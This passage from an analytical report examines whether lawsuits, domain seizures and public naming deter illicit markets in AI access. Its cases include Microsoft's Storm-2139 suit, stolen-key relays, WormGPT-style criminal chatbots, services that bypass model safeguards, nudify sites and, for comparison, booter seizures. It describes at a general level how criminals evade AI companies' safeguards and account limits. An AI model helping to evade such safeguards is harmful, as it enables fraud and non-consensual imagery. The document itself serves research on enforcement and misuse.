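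Microsoft was also less optimistic in court. In the filing that the announcement publicised, it described the defendants as a continuing threat who would probably resume their attacks if they obtained more stolen credentials. A plaintiff has to argue something like this to win a lasting injunction, and a lawsuit might discourage some members but not others. Still, Microsoft was asking the judge to assume that the main defendants were undeterred.

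### What followed

Web and news searches turn up no report that the court has entered a default or a final judgment against any of the defendants. The only news coverage on Law360's page for the case is from January 10, 2025. The court may still have entered a judgment, since default judgments against people who never appear in court often get no press coverage. But other sellers probably wouldn't have heard of it, so it wouldn't have deterred them.

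In a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, Microsoft says the Storm-2139 operation was dismantled and its revenue cut off, but gives no figures and reports no arrests or judgment. It reports arrests, prison sentences or a measured fall in abuse for some other cases on the list, so it does publish such results when it has them.

In February 2025 Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police, and by October, according to Tech Edition, it had done so. Neither Tech Edition nor Microsoft's list mentions any charges. By early December 2026, nearly two years had passed since the lawsuit began. By comparison, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the phishing-kit group fifteen months after Microsoft seized their domains. Prosecutors investigate in secret and may take much longer than that, so charges could still come. So far, the known penalties for the named defendants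 are the loss of a domain and the publication of their names.

There is no public report that the four named people resumed the service. In a study of AI access theft in early 2025, the cloud-security company Sysdig found that relay software with the same name as the tool in Microsoft's complaint remained popular. According to Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek*, one developer who maintained a copy had added models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When DeepSeek released a new reasoning model on January 20, 2025, the developer added it the next day, eleven days after Microsoft's filings became public. Sysdig also found a relay that already held 55 DeepSeek keys.

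This was more likely a case of relay operators adding any popular model as soon as it appears than of displacement, with sellers moving from a company that had sued to one that had not. The developer had started supporting DeepSeek's models some weeks earlier, probably before anyone outside the court knew about the lawsuit.

This is still evidence against quick general deterrence, though it comes from only one developer and a few relays. News of the lawsuit had reached at least some of the channels where such people talk, and the developer kept publishing updates. Nearly all of the free-access projects that Hou and colleagues examined date from 2026, so other people were still willing to enter the wider business of evading AI companies' account rules.

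### Sites that make or publish sexual deepfakes

Some of Storm-2139's alleged customers wanted sexual images of celebrities, which they could have found elsewhere. "Nudify" sites turn an uploaded photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and other sites publish and sell ready-made fakes. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that works on online extremism and abuse, identified 181 websites that can produce fake nudes. Together they received over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest alone received 9 million. Most offered some free use, and some charged as little as $1 an image.

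Sexual deepfake sites are mostly a different business from selling access that bypasses AI safeguards. An article for USENIX, an association of computing researchers, describes nudify services as products built only to make these images, which customers can use without knowing how to get around an AI company's safeguards. Many of the sites run their own models or only publish images, so they may have no stolen account for a provider to close and no AI company's filters to evade. Actions against them therefore show more about how a lawsuit or seizure affects a website than about whether it deters bypass sellers. The legal methods are similar, however, and the operators face similar choices about whether to reopen.

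Four actions stand out:

| Date | Who acted | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | San Francisco City Attorney | 16 sites that make fake nudes | Ten went offline or became unreachable from California |
| June 2025 | Meta | A Hong Kong company that allegedly advertised nudify apps | No reported judgment |
| June 2026 | US Justice Department | Two domains that published fakes of famous women | Both show a police notice; French police arrested an alleged administrator |
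| September 2026 | Manhattan District Attorney | 12 domains that published and sold fakes | All 12 seized; the investigation continues |

Bradbury (2026) reports the San Francisco result in *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*, an article for the security company Malwarebytes. Ten out of sixteen sites is a high success rate for a civil suit, but some of the ten became inaccessible only in California. An operator who blocks Californian visitors has responded to the lawsuit but can still serve customers elsewhere, and may have lost little money. This is closest to what deterrence theory calls restrictive deterrence, because the operator accepts a smaller market and keeps the business.

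Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the Hong Kong company, accusing it of repeatedly getting around Meta's advertising review to promote nudify apps. Meta sued in Hong Kong, where the company is registered and a judgment would bind it, and so avoided the difficulty Microsoft faced in Virginia. Winning would mainly keep one advertiser off Meta's platforms, and the apps could still find customers in other ways.

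The June 2026 seizure was the first under the Take It Down Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The Act, passed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish sexual forgeries of identifiable adults without their consent if the publisher intends or causes harm. It also lets the government confiscate property used in the crime, in this case the domains.

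Italian police had alerted the Americans and shared their evidence with France, where police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on June 10. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, along with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month.

That case combined a seizure with an arrest, so it is hard to use as a test of either one. If the sites stay offline, that may be because their alleged administrator is facing prosecution and has lost the domains. There are no published figures on whether people who run similar sites reacted to the news.

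In *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026), the Manhattan District Attorney's Office describes its September 14 action as the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites. It was the largest by number of domains, but the 12 sites depicted about 1,200 people, while the two sites seized in June depicted 14,000. The number of domains seized is therefore a poor measure of how much harm an action prevents.

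The Manhattan announcement mentions people under investigation but no arrests. The sites were also marketplaces where other people sold their own videos. Those sellers lost a place to sell, but many presumably still have their videos. According to Bradbury, at least one of the sites also let visitors make their own fakes, so the line between publishing images and selling a tool is not always clear. The office says it will keep watching for the sites under new domains, so it evidently expects some of the operators to try to return.

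### Traffic before and after

Use of nudify sites was already rising in December 2023, before any of these lawsuits, when Fortune (2023) reported growing traffic and services that charged $9.99 a month. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* that ten of the leading sites together had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The main domain of one of the best-known sites had 1.98 million visits, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025.

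A rise of 4% to about 10 million means the ten sites together gained roughly 400,000 visits, while the well-known site alone gained about a million. If that site was among the ten, and if its average was typical of April, the other nine together lost around 600,000 visits. Visitors seem to have moved between sites while the total barely changed. The figures don't show why, but when customers move so easily, closing a single site may achieve little.

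Traffic to the leading nudify sites rose slightly over these six months, despite several events that might have reduced it. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act became law, and MrDeepFakes, then the largest site for publishing sexual deepfakes, closed, though its operators attributed this to a loss of data. Meta sued in June. The rise in traffic is evidence against a large general deterrent effect on the sites or a large fall in demand, but not strong evidence against a small change in either. Traffic might have grown faster, as it did in 2023, without the new law and the lawsuits. Nobody has published a comparison group that would settle this.

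The figures cannot show what effect the San Francisco suit had, because the comparison starts in spring 2025, about eight months after the City Attorney sued. A site that closed in late 2024 would have no traffic at either date. Measuring the effect would require monthly visit counts for the 16 sites and their main competitors from early 2024 on, with visits from California counted separately.

Indicator counted 10 million visits to ten leading sites, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 40 million visitors to 181 sites, including general face-swapping and image-editing tools that lack safeguards. The Institute's total may also count people who used several of those sites more than once. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the market quadrupled in a few months.

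Advertising is easier to track. According to Indicator, Meta ran at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram between September 10 and the article's publication in late 2025, and more than 25,000 during the year. All 9,156 ran after Meta sued the company in Hong Kong. That company may have stopped advertising, but others had not. Their risk was small if Meta's systems kept accepting their ads, and a well-publicised lawsuit against one advertiser did not increase it much.

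Closing sites has limited effect, perhaps partly because of how customers find them. For the ten most visited sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study, 52% of traffic came directly, from people who typed the address or had saved it. Another 25% came from search engines and 16% from links on other sites. A seizure cuts off the direct traffic, which should hurt an operator considerably at first, because regular customers have to learn a new address. It has much less effect on traffic from searches and links. A person who searches for a nudify tool after a seizure will find another one.

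Competitors try to attract these customers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* describes ads that used the names of popular tools that no longer existed to attract people still searching for them. Some operators also pay affiliates a commission for each visitor or paying customer they send. An affiliate whose usual site has disappeared can send the same people to a different site the next day. This displacement of customers can happen even if every operator of a seized site quits for good.

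The operators can move too. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that a smaller number of linked groups often ran the sites, and that their shared hosting, branding and legal arrangements helped them evade enforcement. An operator with five sites who loses one can send its visitors to the other four, but arresting that operator might close all five at once.

A count of websites would also miss operators who move to other kinds of service. Some nudify tools are bots inside the messaging app Telegram and don't need a website. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for sites that ordinary search engines can find, and warned that the real number of tools is probably much larger. If operators responded to the 2026 seizures by moving to Telegram, the number of sites would fall, which could be mistaken for deterrence.

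One clearer example of a change within a few months came from app stores. In March 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could easily find nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores by searching for common terms. In June the same searches no longer brought them up, and the researchers concluded that both stores had acted. The stores did not need to identify an operator or persuade a judge. But the researchers did not report whether the apps' users stopped or moved to nudify websites, so this change too may be partly displacement.

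*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the efforts against sexual deepfakes as a patchwork without a shared picture of the technologies involved. This makes deterrence hard to measure, because each body counts what it controls. A city attorney counts closed sites, a prosecutor counts domains, and an advertising platform counts the ads it removes, but none of them can see customers move from one service to another. Investigators established that the two sites seized in June 2026 had 4 million views a month before they closed, but no one has published where those viewers went.

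## What forum and market data show about the trade in AI access

Microsoft chose which of the Storm-2139 messages to publish. Forum archives include posts by many more sellers and buyers, and nobody selected those posts to show that a lawsuit had worked. The archives also begin before the suit, so researchers can check whether a change in the trade started before or after it.

The most useful archive is CrimeBB, which holds more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from cybercrime forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched it to learn how criminals use AI. They published the study in March 2026 with data up to December 10, 2025, and later extended the data to July 10, 2026. It covers the two years before Microsoft sued and the year and a half after, though the study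 was not designed to test the effect of lawsuits.

### How the Cambridge researchers read the forums

The researchers kept every discussion thread that contained a word such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" or "OpenAI", then dropped threads started before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That left 97,895 threads. Many of them have little to do with AI, because one matching post was enough to include a whole thread.

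A program then sorted the threads into 122 topics by similarity, and the researchers judged that 11 of these concerned AI. They checked the program on six forum boards devoted to AI, where nearly every thread should have fit some topic, and found that it left 43.7% of the threads unsorted. The topic counts are therefore too low, perhaps by almost half, and are better for following a topic over time than for judging its size. The trends could also mislead if the program missed more threads in some years than in others, and the researchers warn that it may miss new subjects more often.

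Two of the researchers also read 3,203 threads themselves. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across the topics, and a language model identified the other 2,603 as being about AI-assisted coding. The coding threads were longer and more detailed, but on their own they gave a misleading picture of what forum members did with AI. One of the researchers then read more than 20,000 further discussions.

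The data come from forums that anyone can join, so they leave out sellers who work by invitation or in private chats, who have the most to hide. If a lawsuit pushed a seller from a public forum into a private group, the data would show one fewer seller even if that person kept selling.

### Fading interest in criminal chatbots

AI was a small part of forum discussion. The 11 AI topics never had more than 100 threads a month, and no more than about 25 threads at any time discussed WormGPT, the best-known chatbot for criminals. Many posts about such chatbots were requests for free access. Other people speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the tools could not write working code without a lot of help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully.

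Discussion of these chatbots has declined since early 2024. Forum members turned mostly to bypassing the safeguards of ordinary commercial models, and for a while had some success. After late 2024 they grew frustrated, because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many said that the Chinese company DeepSeek put weaker safeguards on its models than American companies did.

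Some then began sharing methods for open models that people run on their own computers. The developer cannot fix a copy that someone has already downloaded, so a method that works once keeps working. But these models are slower and generally much worse, and they need powerful hardware.

Few people seem to be selling open models without safeguards. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found only 32 that involved such models. Twenty promoted applications, and the other twelve were do-it-yourself instructions. The search relied on the names of known models, so it would have missed sellers who kept the model's name secret. But people can download these models free, so one would expect few listings anyway.

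Talk about criminal chatbots began to decline about a year before Microsoft sued in December 2024, so the lawsuit cannot have started the decline. Two other changes came closer to the lawsuit. Developers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums until late 2024, and the frustration over short-lived methods began at about the same time.

The lawsuit is still an unlikely cause. Forum members complained that the methods had stopped working, which fear of a lawsuit would not explain. Microsoft had sued over stolen keys and forbidden images, which is a different business from selling chatbots advertised as able to write malicious code. Sellers also kept launching criminal chatbots in 2025, though apparently fewer.

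Hughes and colleagues think the AI companies' safeguards have kept misuse from growing by making it slow and costly. This is more believable because they are sceptical of the AI industry, and they describe the finding as possibly counter-intuitive for a critical paper. But it is their interpretation of forum posts, and they had no comparison group of models whose safeguards had stayed the same.

### Accounts for sale, and the first half of 2026

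The resale of ordinary accounts shows no similar decline. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in accounts on the main chatbot services. They also describe requests for help evading bans, much like those forum members used to make about social media. Many buyers had reached the usage limits of their own subscriptions and wanted a cheap premium account.

Threads about reselling OpenAI credit became more common within months of ChatGPT's release. In 2023 the security company Sophos searched four criminal forums. Its write-up, *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, describes stolen ChatGPT accounts as a common subject of posts about AI, especially on Breach Forums, a site that specialises in stolen data.

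For the first half of 2026, the Cambridge researchers enlarged their collection to 175,290 threads and read 575 of them. They had added 77,395 threads in seven months, compared with 97,895 in the previous three years. Much of the growth probably came from AI becoming a common topic in every kind of conversation, and the archive may also have added forums, so the growth is weak evidence about sales.

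The main change in the posts was that forum members had taken up Anthropic's Claude for writing code, as legitimate programmers had. Most used it for ordinary programming inside illegal businesses, work that did not require bypassing safeguards. Those who did want to bypass them described increasingly elaborate methods. Members also talked more about phone farms, which are racks of real mobile phones used to get around companies' limits on accounts per device.

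Fraud against buyers rose noticeably too. Sellers offered access to Claude, or upgrades to its most expensive subscription, and did not deliver. This is hard to interpret as a sign of deterrence, because swindlers go where there are many eager buyers, so demand for cheap access was probably growing. Genuine access might also have become scarcer because of Anthropic's account checks or legal threats, but the forum posts do not show which explanation is right. Fraud may itself discourage buyers, perhaps more than legal action does, since someone who has lost money to fake sellers may well give up and pay the official price.

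### WormGPT and the naming of its developer

WormGPT closed at the same time as a journalist publicly identified its developer. No company or prosecutor was involved, so this comes close to a test of public naming by itself.

Sancho and Ciancaglini report in *Hype vs. Reality*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, that the seller asked €100 a month or €550 a year, and €5,000 for a private installation. The developer, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal, told the journalist Brian Krebs that about 200 customers had paid. Krebs published the interview and the developer's name, which he had found by following old forum nicknames to social media accounts (Krebs on Security, 2023). If all 200 customers had bought a year's access, they would have paid about €110,000 in total. The developer claimed to have done only 30 to 35% of the work, and so would have had to share that money.

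| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The developer announces the project on Hack Forums, a large English-language site |
| June 2023 | Sales begin |
| July 2023 | A security company publishes a test in which WormGPT writes a persuasive fraudulent email |
| End of July 2023 | WormGPT's sales channel complains about press coverage |
| August 7, 2023 | A developer announces limits on what customers may ask |
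| August 8, 2023 | Krebs on Security names the main developer, and sales stop |
| August 9, 2023 | Another seller offers Evil-GPT as an alternative |

Sources disagree about some of these dates. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates WormGPT's start to July 2023, probably because it became widely known then. Hughes and colleagues quote a closing statement almost identical to WormGPT's, from a chatbot they do not name, and date it to the second quarter of 2024. Sophos and Trend Micro both put the closure in August 2023, so the later date probably reflects a repost or a mistake.

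WormGPT's sellers gave media attention as a main reason for stopping in their closing post, and the timing fits. The developer also had more to lose than most sellers. They had just finished a degree in information technology, hoped to move into legitimate security work, and lived in a European Union country whose police could easily have found them. Exposure may have put off customers too. Sophos found a post on XSS, a Russian-language forum, suggesting that people avoid WormGPT because it had attracted so much coverage.

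The sellers may also have blamed journalists as an excuse to leave with their customers' annual fees. Their same post supports this explanation, because it described WormGPT as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could get equal or better results with well-known methods. The developer had told Krebs much the same, though they claimed that a large dataset made the product different. One customer complained that their licence had stopped working, and users on two forums called the project a scam.

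The developer did not seem to panic before the closure either. They talked freely to Krebs and called themselves "an open book". By then they had spent weeks blocking some subjects, such as ransomware and financial crime, and had removed the original advertisement. The public naming came later, so it can't have caused these changes, though the earlier press coverage may have.

But a poor product doesn't explain why sales stopped on that particular day. About 200 people had paid within two months or so, and Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model on offer at Hack Forums. A swindler would have had reason to continue while the money came in. Exposure probably decided when the developer quit. In Becker's terms, the developer had little more to gain from selling a weak product and a lot to lose by being known, so even a modest rise in risk could have made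 quitting the better choice.

Publicity also worked as advertising. One reader commented under Krebs's article that the developer would have given up much earlier if alarming stories had not been driving sales. This is only an anonymous opinion, but other sellers' next actions are consistent with it.

### Sellers who took over the name

Sancho and Ciancaglini found that new products at first became more common in the weeks after one developer was named, which suggests that the naming did not frighten others. Before WormGPT closed, a Telegram channel was offering FraudGPT and three similar services for between $90 a month and $200 for life. WolfGPT appeared on July 28 and another imitator a day later. Evil-GPT, which appeared the day after WormGPT closed, cost $10. A user reported that it seemed to need a key from OpenAI, so it probably just passed requests to ChatGPT.

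FraudGPT and the three products sold alongside it had disappeared from the Telegram channel by the end of August. Events in Portugal may have alarmed their seller. But Sancho and Ciancaglini found no proof that the products worked, and a seller with nothing to deliver would have had to leave soon anyway.

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original business closed. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks found two unrelated products that used it, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*. One, posted in October 2024, was based on a model from the French company Mistral. The other, posted on February 25, 2025, was based on xAI's Grok. It appeared 46 days after Microsoft's complaint became public, so the lawsuit did not deter its seller, if they had heard of it.

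A third version, marketed as WormGPT 4, went on sale around September 27, 2025. According to Unit 42, it cost $50 a month or $220 for life, and its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. People can subscribe without buying anything, so that figure is an upper limit on interest, not a count of customers. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, thought it extremely unlikely that any of the newer services was connected to the original. They also found a website using the WormGPT name that claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, but they doubted the claim.

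The press exposed a developer in Portugal and made the product famous, and other people then used that fame to sell their own versions. A count of closed services would miss this replacement. Exposure may still have deterred the original developer, who has no known part in the later versions.

Prices also give little sign that fear of exposure drove sellers out. If it had, the remaining sellers could have charged more, but a month of WormGPT 4 cost about half as much as a month of the original WormGPT. By July 2025 people could also get KawaiiGPT, a similar tool, free from a public code-sharing site, and its maker claimed more than 500 registered users. One newer service, Xanthorox, charged $300 a month, so prices did not fall everywhere. But cheap and free substitutes explain most of these prices better than legal risk does.

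Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking prices for another product, sexual images that sellers make with weakly protected or altered AI, because they think a rising price would show that safeguards were making the work harder. One advertisement from the second quarter of 2023 offered a fake nude for $1, or 90 for $75. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 2026 survey, some sites still charged as little as $1. These are the lowest prices from two very different samples, so they are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that sellers had started charging more for extra risk.

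### Why security companies and academics disagree

Ciancaglini and Sancho of Trend Micro wrote at the end of 2025 that the market for criminal chatbots "continues to thrive", which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge finding that people had been losing interest since early 2024. Part of the difference is that the Trend Micro researchers followed the services themselves, many of them on Telegram, while the Cambridge researchers followed conversations on forums. A business that moved its advertising from forums to Telegram would disappear from the Cambridge data but remain in Trend Micro's.

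The Trend Micro account also describes fewer new names than before and a handful of sellers who last longer. Such a market could produce less forum talk but just as many sales. If that happened, lawsuits could do more damage than they would in a market of many sellers who vanish within weeks.

Nobody knows how many sales those businesses make. Security companies see only advertisements, prices and channel subscribers. They also sell protection against the threats they describe. Unit 42 calls the chatbots a new baseline for digital risk in an article that also advertises its AI security assessment. Its tests showed that WormGPT 4 could write a basic program for locking files, but not that a criminal had ever used such a program.

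Security companies do not always exaggerate this trade. In 2023 Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI on each of two forums, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) reported that Trend Micro still knew of only one genuine criminal model, the original WormGPT, and that sellers were moving towards services that bypass the safeguards of commercial models.

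Hughes and colleagues summarise a study, based on work from 2023, of 212 services that sold ways to bypass AI safeguards. The study found that these services relied on eight underlying AI services. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe the same dependence at the end of 2025. Xanthorox, for instance, was advertised as running an unrestricted model on its own computers, but their tests suggested that it passed requests to commercial models from companies such as Google. So the sellers of most branded chatbots probably still depend on companies that can cut them off or sue them.

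### Stolen access a year after the seizure

A year after Microsoft's seizure, other people were openly selling stolen access. The security company Pillar Security set up decoy servers that looked like poorly protected AI systems and recorded who tried to get in. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, counted 35,000 attack sessions over about 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026.

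Pillar linked some of this activity to a single marketplace. Automated programs scanned the internet for unprotected servers, and two to eight hours later someone tested what each server could do and how good its answers were, according to SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’*. The marketplace then offered customers access to more than 30 models. It advertised on Telegram and Discord and accepted cryptocurrency or PayPal.

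PayPal is a surprising choice for anyone afraid of being identified, because it is an American company that keeps records and is subject to American courts. The sellers may have used accounts in other people's names. If not, they seem to have thought a lawsuit was unlikely, even after one of the most widely reported cases in the business.

Storm-2139 allegedly used keys belonging to Microsoft's customers, whereas the marketplace's operation targeted servers that organisations run themselves and had left open. That might be displacement, with thieves turning to victims who have no large company's lawyers behind them, but it might equally be that more organisations are running their own AI servers and forgetting to secure them. Researchers would need to know what the same people had been stealing a year earlier to tell which explanation is right.

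The 35,000 sessions do not show how large the trade is. A decoy records attempts to get in, and a single program can make thousands of them without anyone buying anything. The total also depends on how many decoys Pillar set up. Cohen and Fogel attribute the sessions to several attackers, not just to the marketplace. SecurityWeek reported that by late January, 60% of the traffic came from what was probably a separate operation, which was only exploring servers that connect AI models to other software. There is also no earlier count from the same decoys to show whether attacks rose or fell after Microsoft's lawsuit.

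### Relays and their customers

Relays are the more visible part of the trade. Matt Lenhard investigated them in July 2026, and the software developer Simon Willison summarised the results on his website in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026). According to Willison, the relays are mostly a Chinese business, and their operators get cheap access by abusing free trials or by sending requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. Some pay with stolen cards, or pay normally and then get the bank to reverse the charge.

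The software that runs these relays is free and has legitimate uses, such as spreading a company's own requests across several accounts, so a court would struggle to ban it. Lenhard's main source was a single Chinese-language forum thread, so the account may describe the operators who post there better than it describes the trade as a whole.

More systematic evidence comes from academic research, because some customers are researchers who publish the code behind their experiments. The code includes the web address to which it sends requests, so it shows which service they used. *Real Money, Fake Models* first examined 2,113 papers with published code from two major conferences held in 2024. Of these, 92 used commercial AI models, and 21 of the 92 relied on at least one unofficial service that hid where its access came from. A search for the same addresses in other public code brought the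 totals to 17 such services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

These customers put the seller's address in public files under their own names, so they were clearly not trying to hide. Presumably it had not occurred to them that anyone would mind. Most worked in places where American companies restrict access, and there is no reason to think they wanted forbidden output.

The services did not reliably remove safeguards either. In tests of three of them, some answers were less harmful than those from the official service, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness, probably because customers did not always get the model they had paid for. Of 24 model connections tested, 11 failed a check meant to identify the underlying model. On a set of medical questions, one of Google's models scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the unofficial ones.

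Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to anonymous individuals, and only one had a valid company registration in China. A plaintiff would therefore have to sue almost all of them as unnamed "John Doe" defendants. Four of the 17 had already shut down by the time the researchers finished writing, apparently without any lawsuit. If nearly a quarter of such services disappear anyway, a company that sued ten of them and later found two or three gone would have little evidence that its lawsuits were the cause.

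New relays seem to replace the ones that close. *What the Middleman Delivers* tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in late 2026, ten of them below the official price. The researchers found the first batch by asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for recommendations, so the AI companies' own products were directing customers to resellers. All 20 had English-language sites and took credit cards or PayPal. The sample was not random and left out services that accept only cryptocurrency, so it can't show how many relays exist. But ordinary customers could still find and pay for one without much trouble almost two years after Microsoft sued.

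Seven of the ten cheap relays gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, the gap could be chance (p = 0.07). Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens, the units of text that customers pay for, than the official service did for identical requests. Anyone using relay prices to measure deterrence would have to allow for these differences, because a relay can keep its advertised price steady and pass on higher costs by supplying a worse model or padding the bill.

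These customers also make it harder to judge whether a lawsuit has succeeded. If a company closed a relay and its users moved to a downloaded Chinese model, the company would have enforced its account rules and lost some potential customers but prevented little harm. If a few of the users were running fraud through the relay because it hid their identity, closing it might matter a great deal, but none of the counts separates these users from the rest.

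### What a fair test would need

No study has compared the trade before and after Microsoft's lawsuit with a control group that the lawsuit could not have affected. The Cambridge archive might make this possible because it has monthly counts of threads about reselling OpenAI credit from before and after January 2025, when the case became public. Researchers could compare these with counts of threads about reselling something unrelated, such as streaming accounts, to allow for general changes in the forums.

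The small numbers would limit what researchers could detect. If the forums had 20 threads a month about resale (an invented figure) and the lawsuit cut that by a fifth, the drop of four would be hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation, which is about four or five threads in either direction. Over a full year on each side of the lawsuit, the totals would be 240 and 192. That difference is a little more than twice what chance would usually produce, so researchers could probably detect it. However, forum threads tend to come in bursts, which makes chance differences larger than this calculation allows.

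A longer period also adds more alternative explanations. In the year after January 2025, AI companies launched several generations of new models, which could have changed what people wanted to buy. The study would also have to follow sellers who left the forums for Telegram.

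## Before and after: seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites

Researchers have run before-and-after tests on booters, the websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. They have weekly counts of attacks going back years, and police have seized booter sites in large batches on known dates. Booters work much like the resale of AI access. Sellers advertise openly, charge small monthly fees and often resell other people's capacity.

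*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes subscriptions to DDoS-for-hire sites, or "booters", that start at a few dollars, with unlimited use for about $20 a month. Customers often want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and some teenagers have disrupted school exams. Police believe that most customers are minors, and many customers wrongly think that using a booter is legal. Sellers encourage this mistake by calling their product a "stresser", as if people bought it to test their own servers.

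### How outsiders count the attacks

Many booters rely on amplification. The attacker sends small requests to badly configured machines and forges the return address, so that the machines send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers place decoys, called honeypots, among those machines. A honeypot records the victim's address and the time of the attack, but sends no traffic to the victim.

Honeypots of this type miss attacks that send traffic straight to the target. Most booter attacks used amplification when researchers first studied the takedowns. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues checked their honeypots against leaked logs from Webstresser, then one of the largest booters. The honeypots had recorded about 97% of the attacks that used any of three common protocols, but only 33% of all Webstresser's attacks.

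About three-quarters of booters also display a running total of their attacks to impress customers, and researchers record these totals every week. Sellers could invent the figures. Collier and colleagues found one booter that had started counting at 150,000, and they excluded another whose totals were regularly multiples of 1,000. But they found no sign of faking in the ten busiest booters' figures, which also dropped at the same times as the honeypot counts.

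### The December 2018 seizures

On December 19, 2018, the FBI announced that it had seized 15 booter domains and arrested three operators. Seven services went offline at once. The other domains were duplicates or belonged to sites that were not working. Two teams presented studies of the effect at the same conference in 2019.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined traffic records from two internet providers and a large internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to each other. The team bought subscriptions from four booters and attacked its own equipment to learn what booter attacks look like. One premium package cost $178.84 and promised at least 80 gigabits a second, but delivered about 20. The team compared daily traffic in the 30 and 40 days before the seizure with periods of the same length after it.

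After the seizures, traffic to the machines that booters (DDoS-for-hire sites) use to amplify attacks fell sharply. For two commonly abused protocols, it dropped to between 5% and 40% of its earlier level, depending on the network and the period. But the traffic those machines sent to victims did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of systems under attack. One seized booter moved to a spare domain that its operator had registered six months earlier, and three days after the seizure the new site was among the million most visited in the world. Customers could log in with their old accounts.

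Collier and colleagues found a larger effect. Their honeypots recorded about 32% fewer attacks than expected for ten weeks. Attacks fell by 49% on American addresses and 27% on British ones, but did not change significantly on French ones, perhaps because France had its own French-language booters.

The two teams' results agree more than they appear to. Collier and colleagues used honeypots, which pose as amplifying machines, so both teams measured what booters send to such machines, and both found that it fell. They differ on the effect on victims, but only Kopp and colleagues measured the traffic that reached them.

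Part of the explanation may be the size of the attacks each method counts. Kopp and colleagues counted a system as under attack only if the traffic peaked above one gigabit a second and came from more than ten machines. These rules excluded 78% of the targets they would otherwise have counted. A honeypot records an attack of any size after a handful of packets. If customers with cheap subscriptions stopped for some weeks while more serious attackers carried on, the honeypot count would fall a lot, but the number of large attacks would fall very little.

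Kopp and colleagues also saw only part of the traffic. When they attacked their own equipment with the most effective method, about 81% of the traffic arrived over a paid connection that the exchange's records do not cover. They had four months of data, while Collier and colleagues had almost three years of weekly counts and could adjust for seasonal changes.

Collier and colleagues suggest that the other team found a smaller effect because it didn't adjust for the season. That would be right if attacks normally rise at Christmas, as the FBI expected when it acted just before the holiday. But NETSCOUT, which sells protection against these attacks, has years of data in which attacks tend to fall at the end of the year. If that was also true in 2018, part of the 32% drop was probably the usual seasonal decline.

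Another reason to be cautious about the larger estimate is that Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the level their model predicted, and then matched those periods to news events. Their timeline has 13 events in less than three years, so a random dip would quite often fall close to one of them. The December 2018 drop is more convincing because the booters' own totals fell too.

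The honeypot count is probably the better measure of attacks by ordinary customers. Traffic at the victim's end is a better measure of the damage done, and the seizure made no measurable difference to it. Kopp and colleagues concluded that seizing websites does little for victims as long as the amplifying machines stay online, since other attackers can still use them. This explains why attacks could continue, but not why traffic to those machines fell so far without a matching fall in the traffic they sent out.

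### One large seller or many

In April 2018 police took down a single booter, Webstresser, seizing its domain and arresting its alleged administrators. After a two-week delay, attacks in the same data fell by about 21% for three weeks. Some smaller booters disappeared at the same time, apparently because they had been reselling Webstresser's capacity. But attacks on Dutch addresses rose by 146%, which Collier and colleagues took to be revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

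The December 2018 seizures also changed who supplied the market. Three large booters had dominated it, and the FBI closed two of them. The third ended up with about 60% of a slowly recovering market. Attacks did not start increasing again until March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. From then on, the attack totals that booters reported kept rising while the honeypot count stayed flat. Collier and colleagues think that sellers were moving from amplification to networks of infected computers, which honeypots do not detect. A researcher with only the honeypot data would have mistaken this change of method for a lasting success of the seizures.

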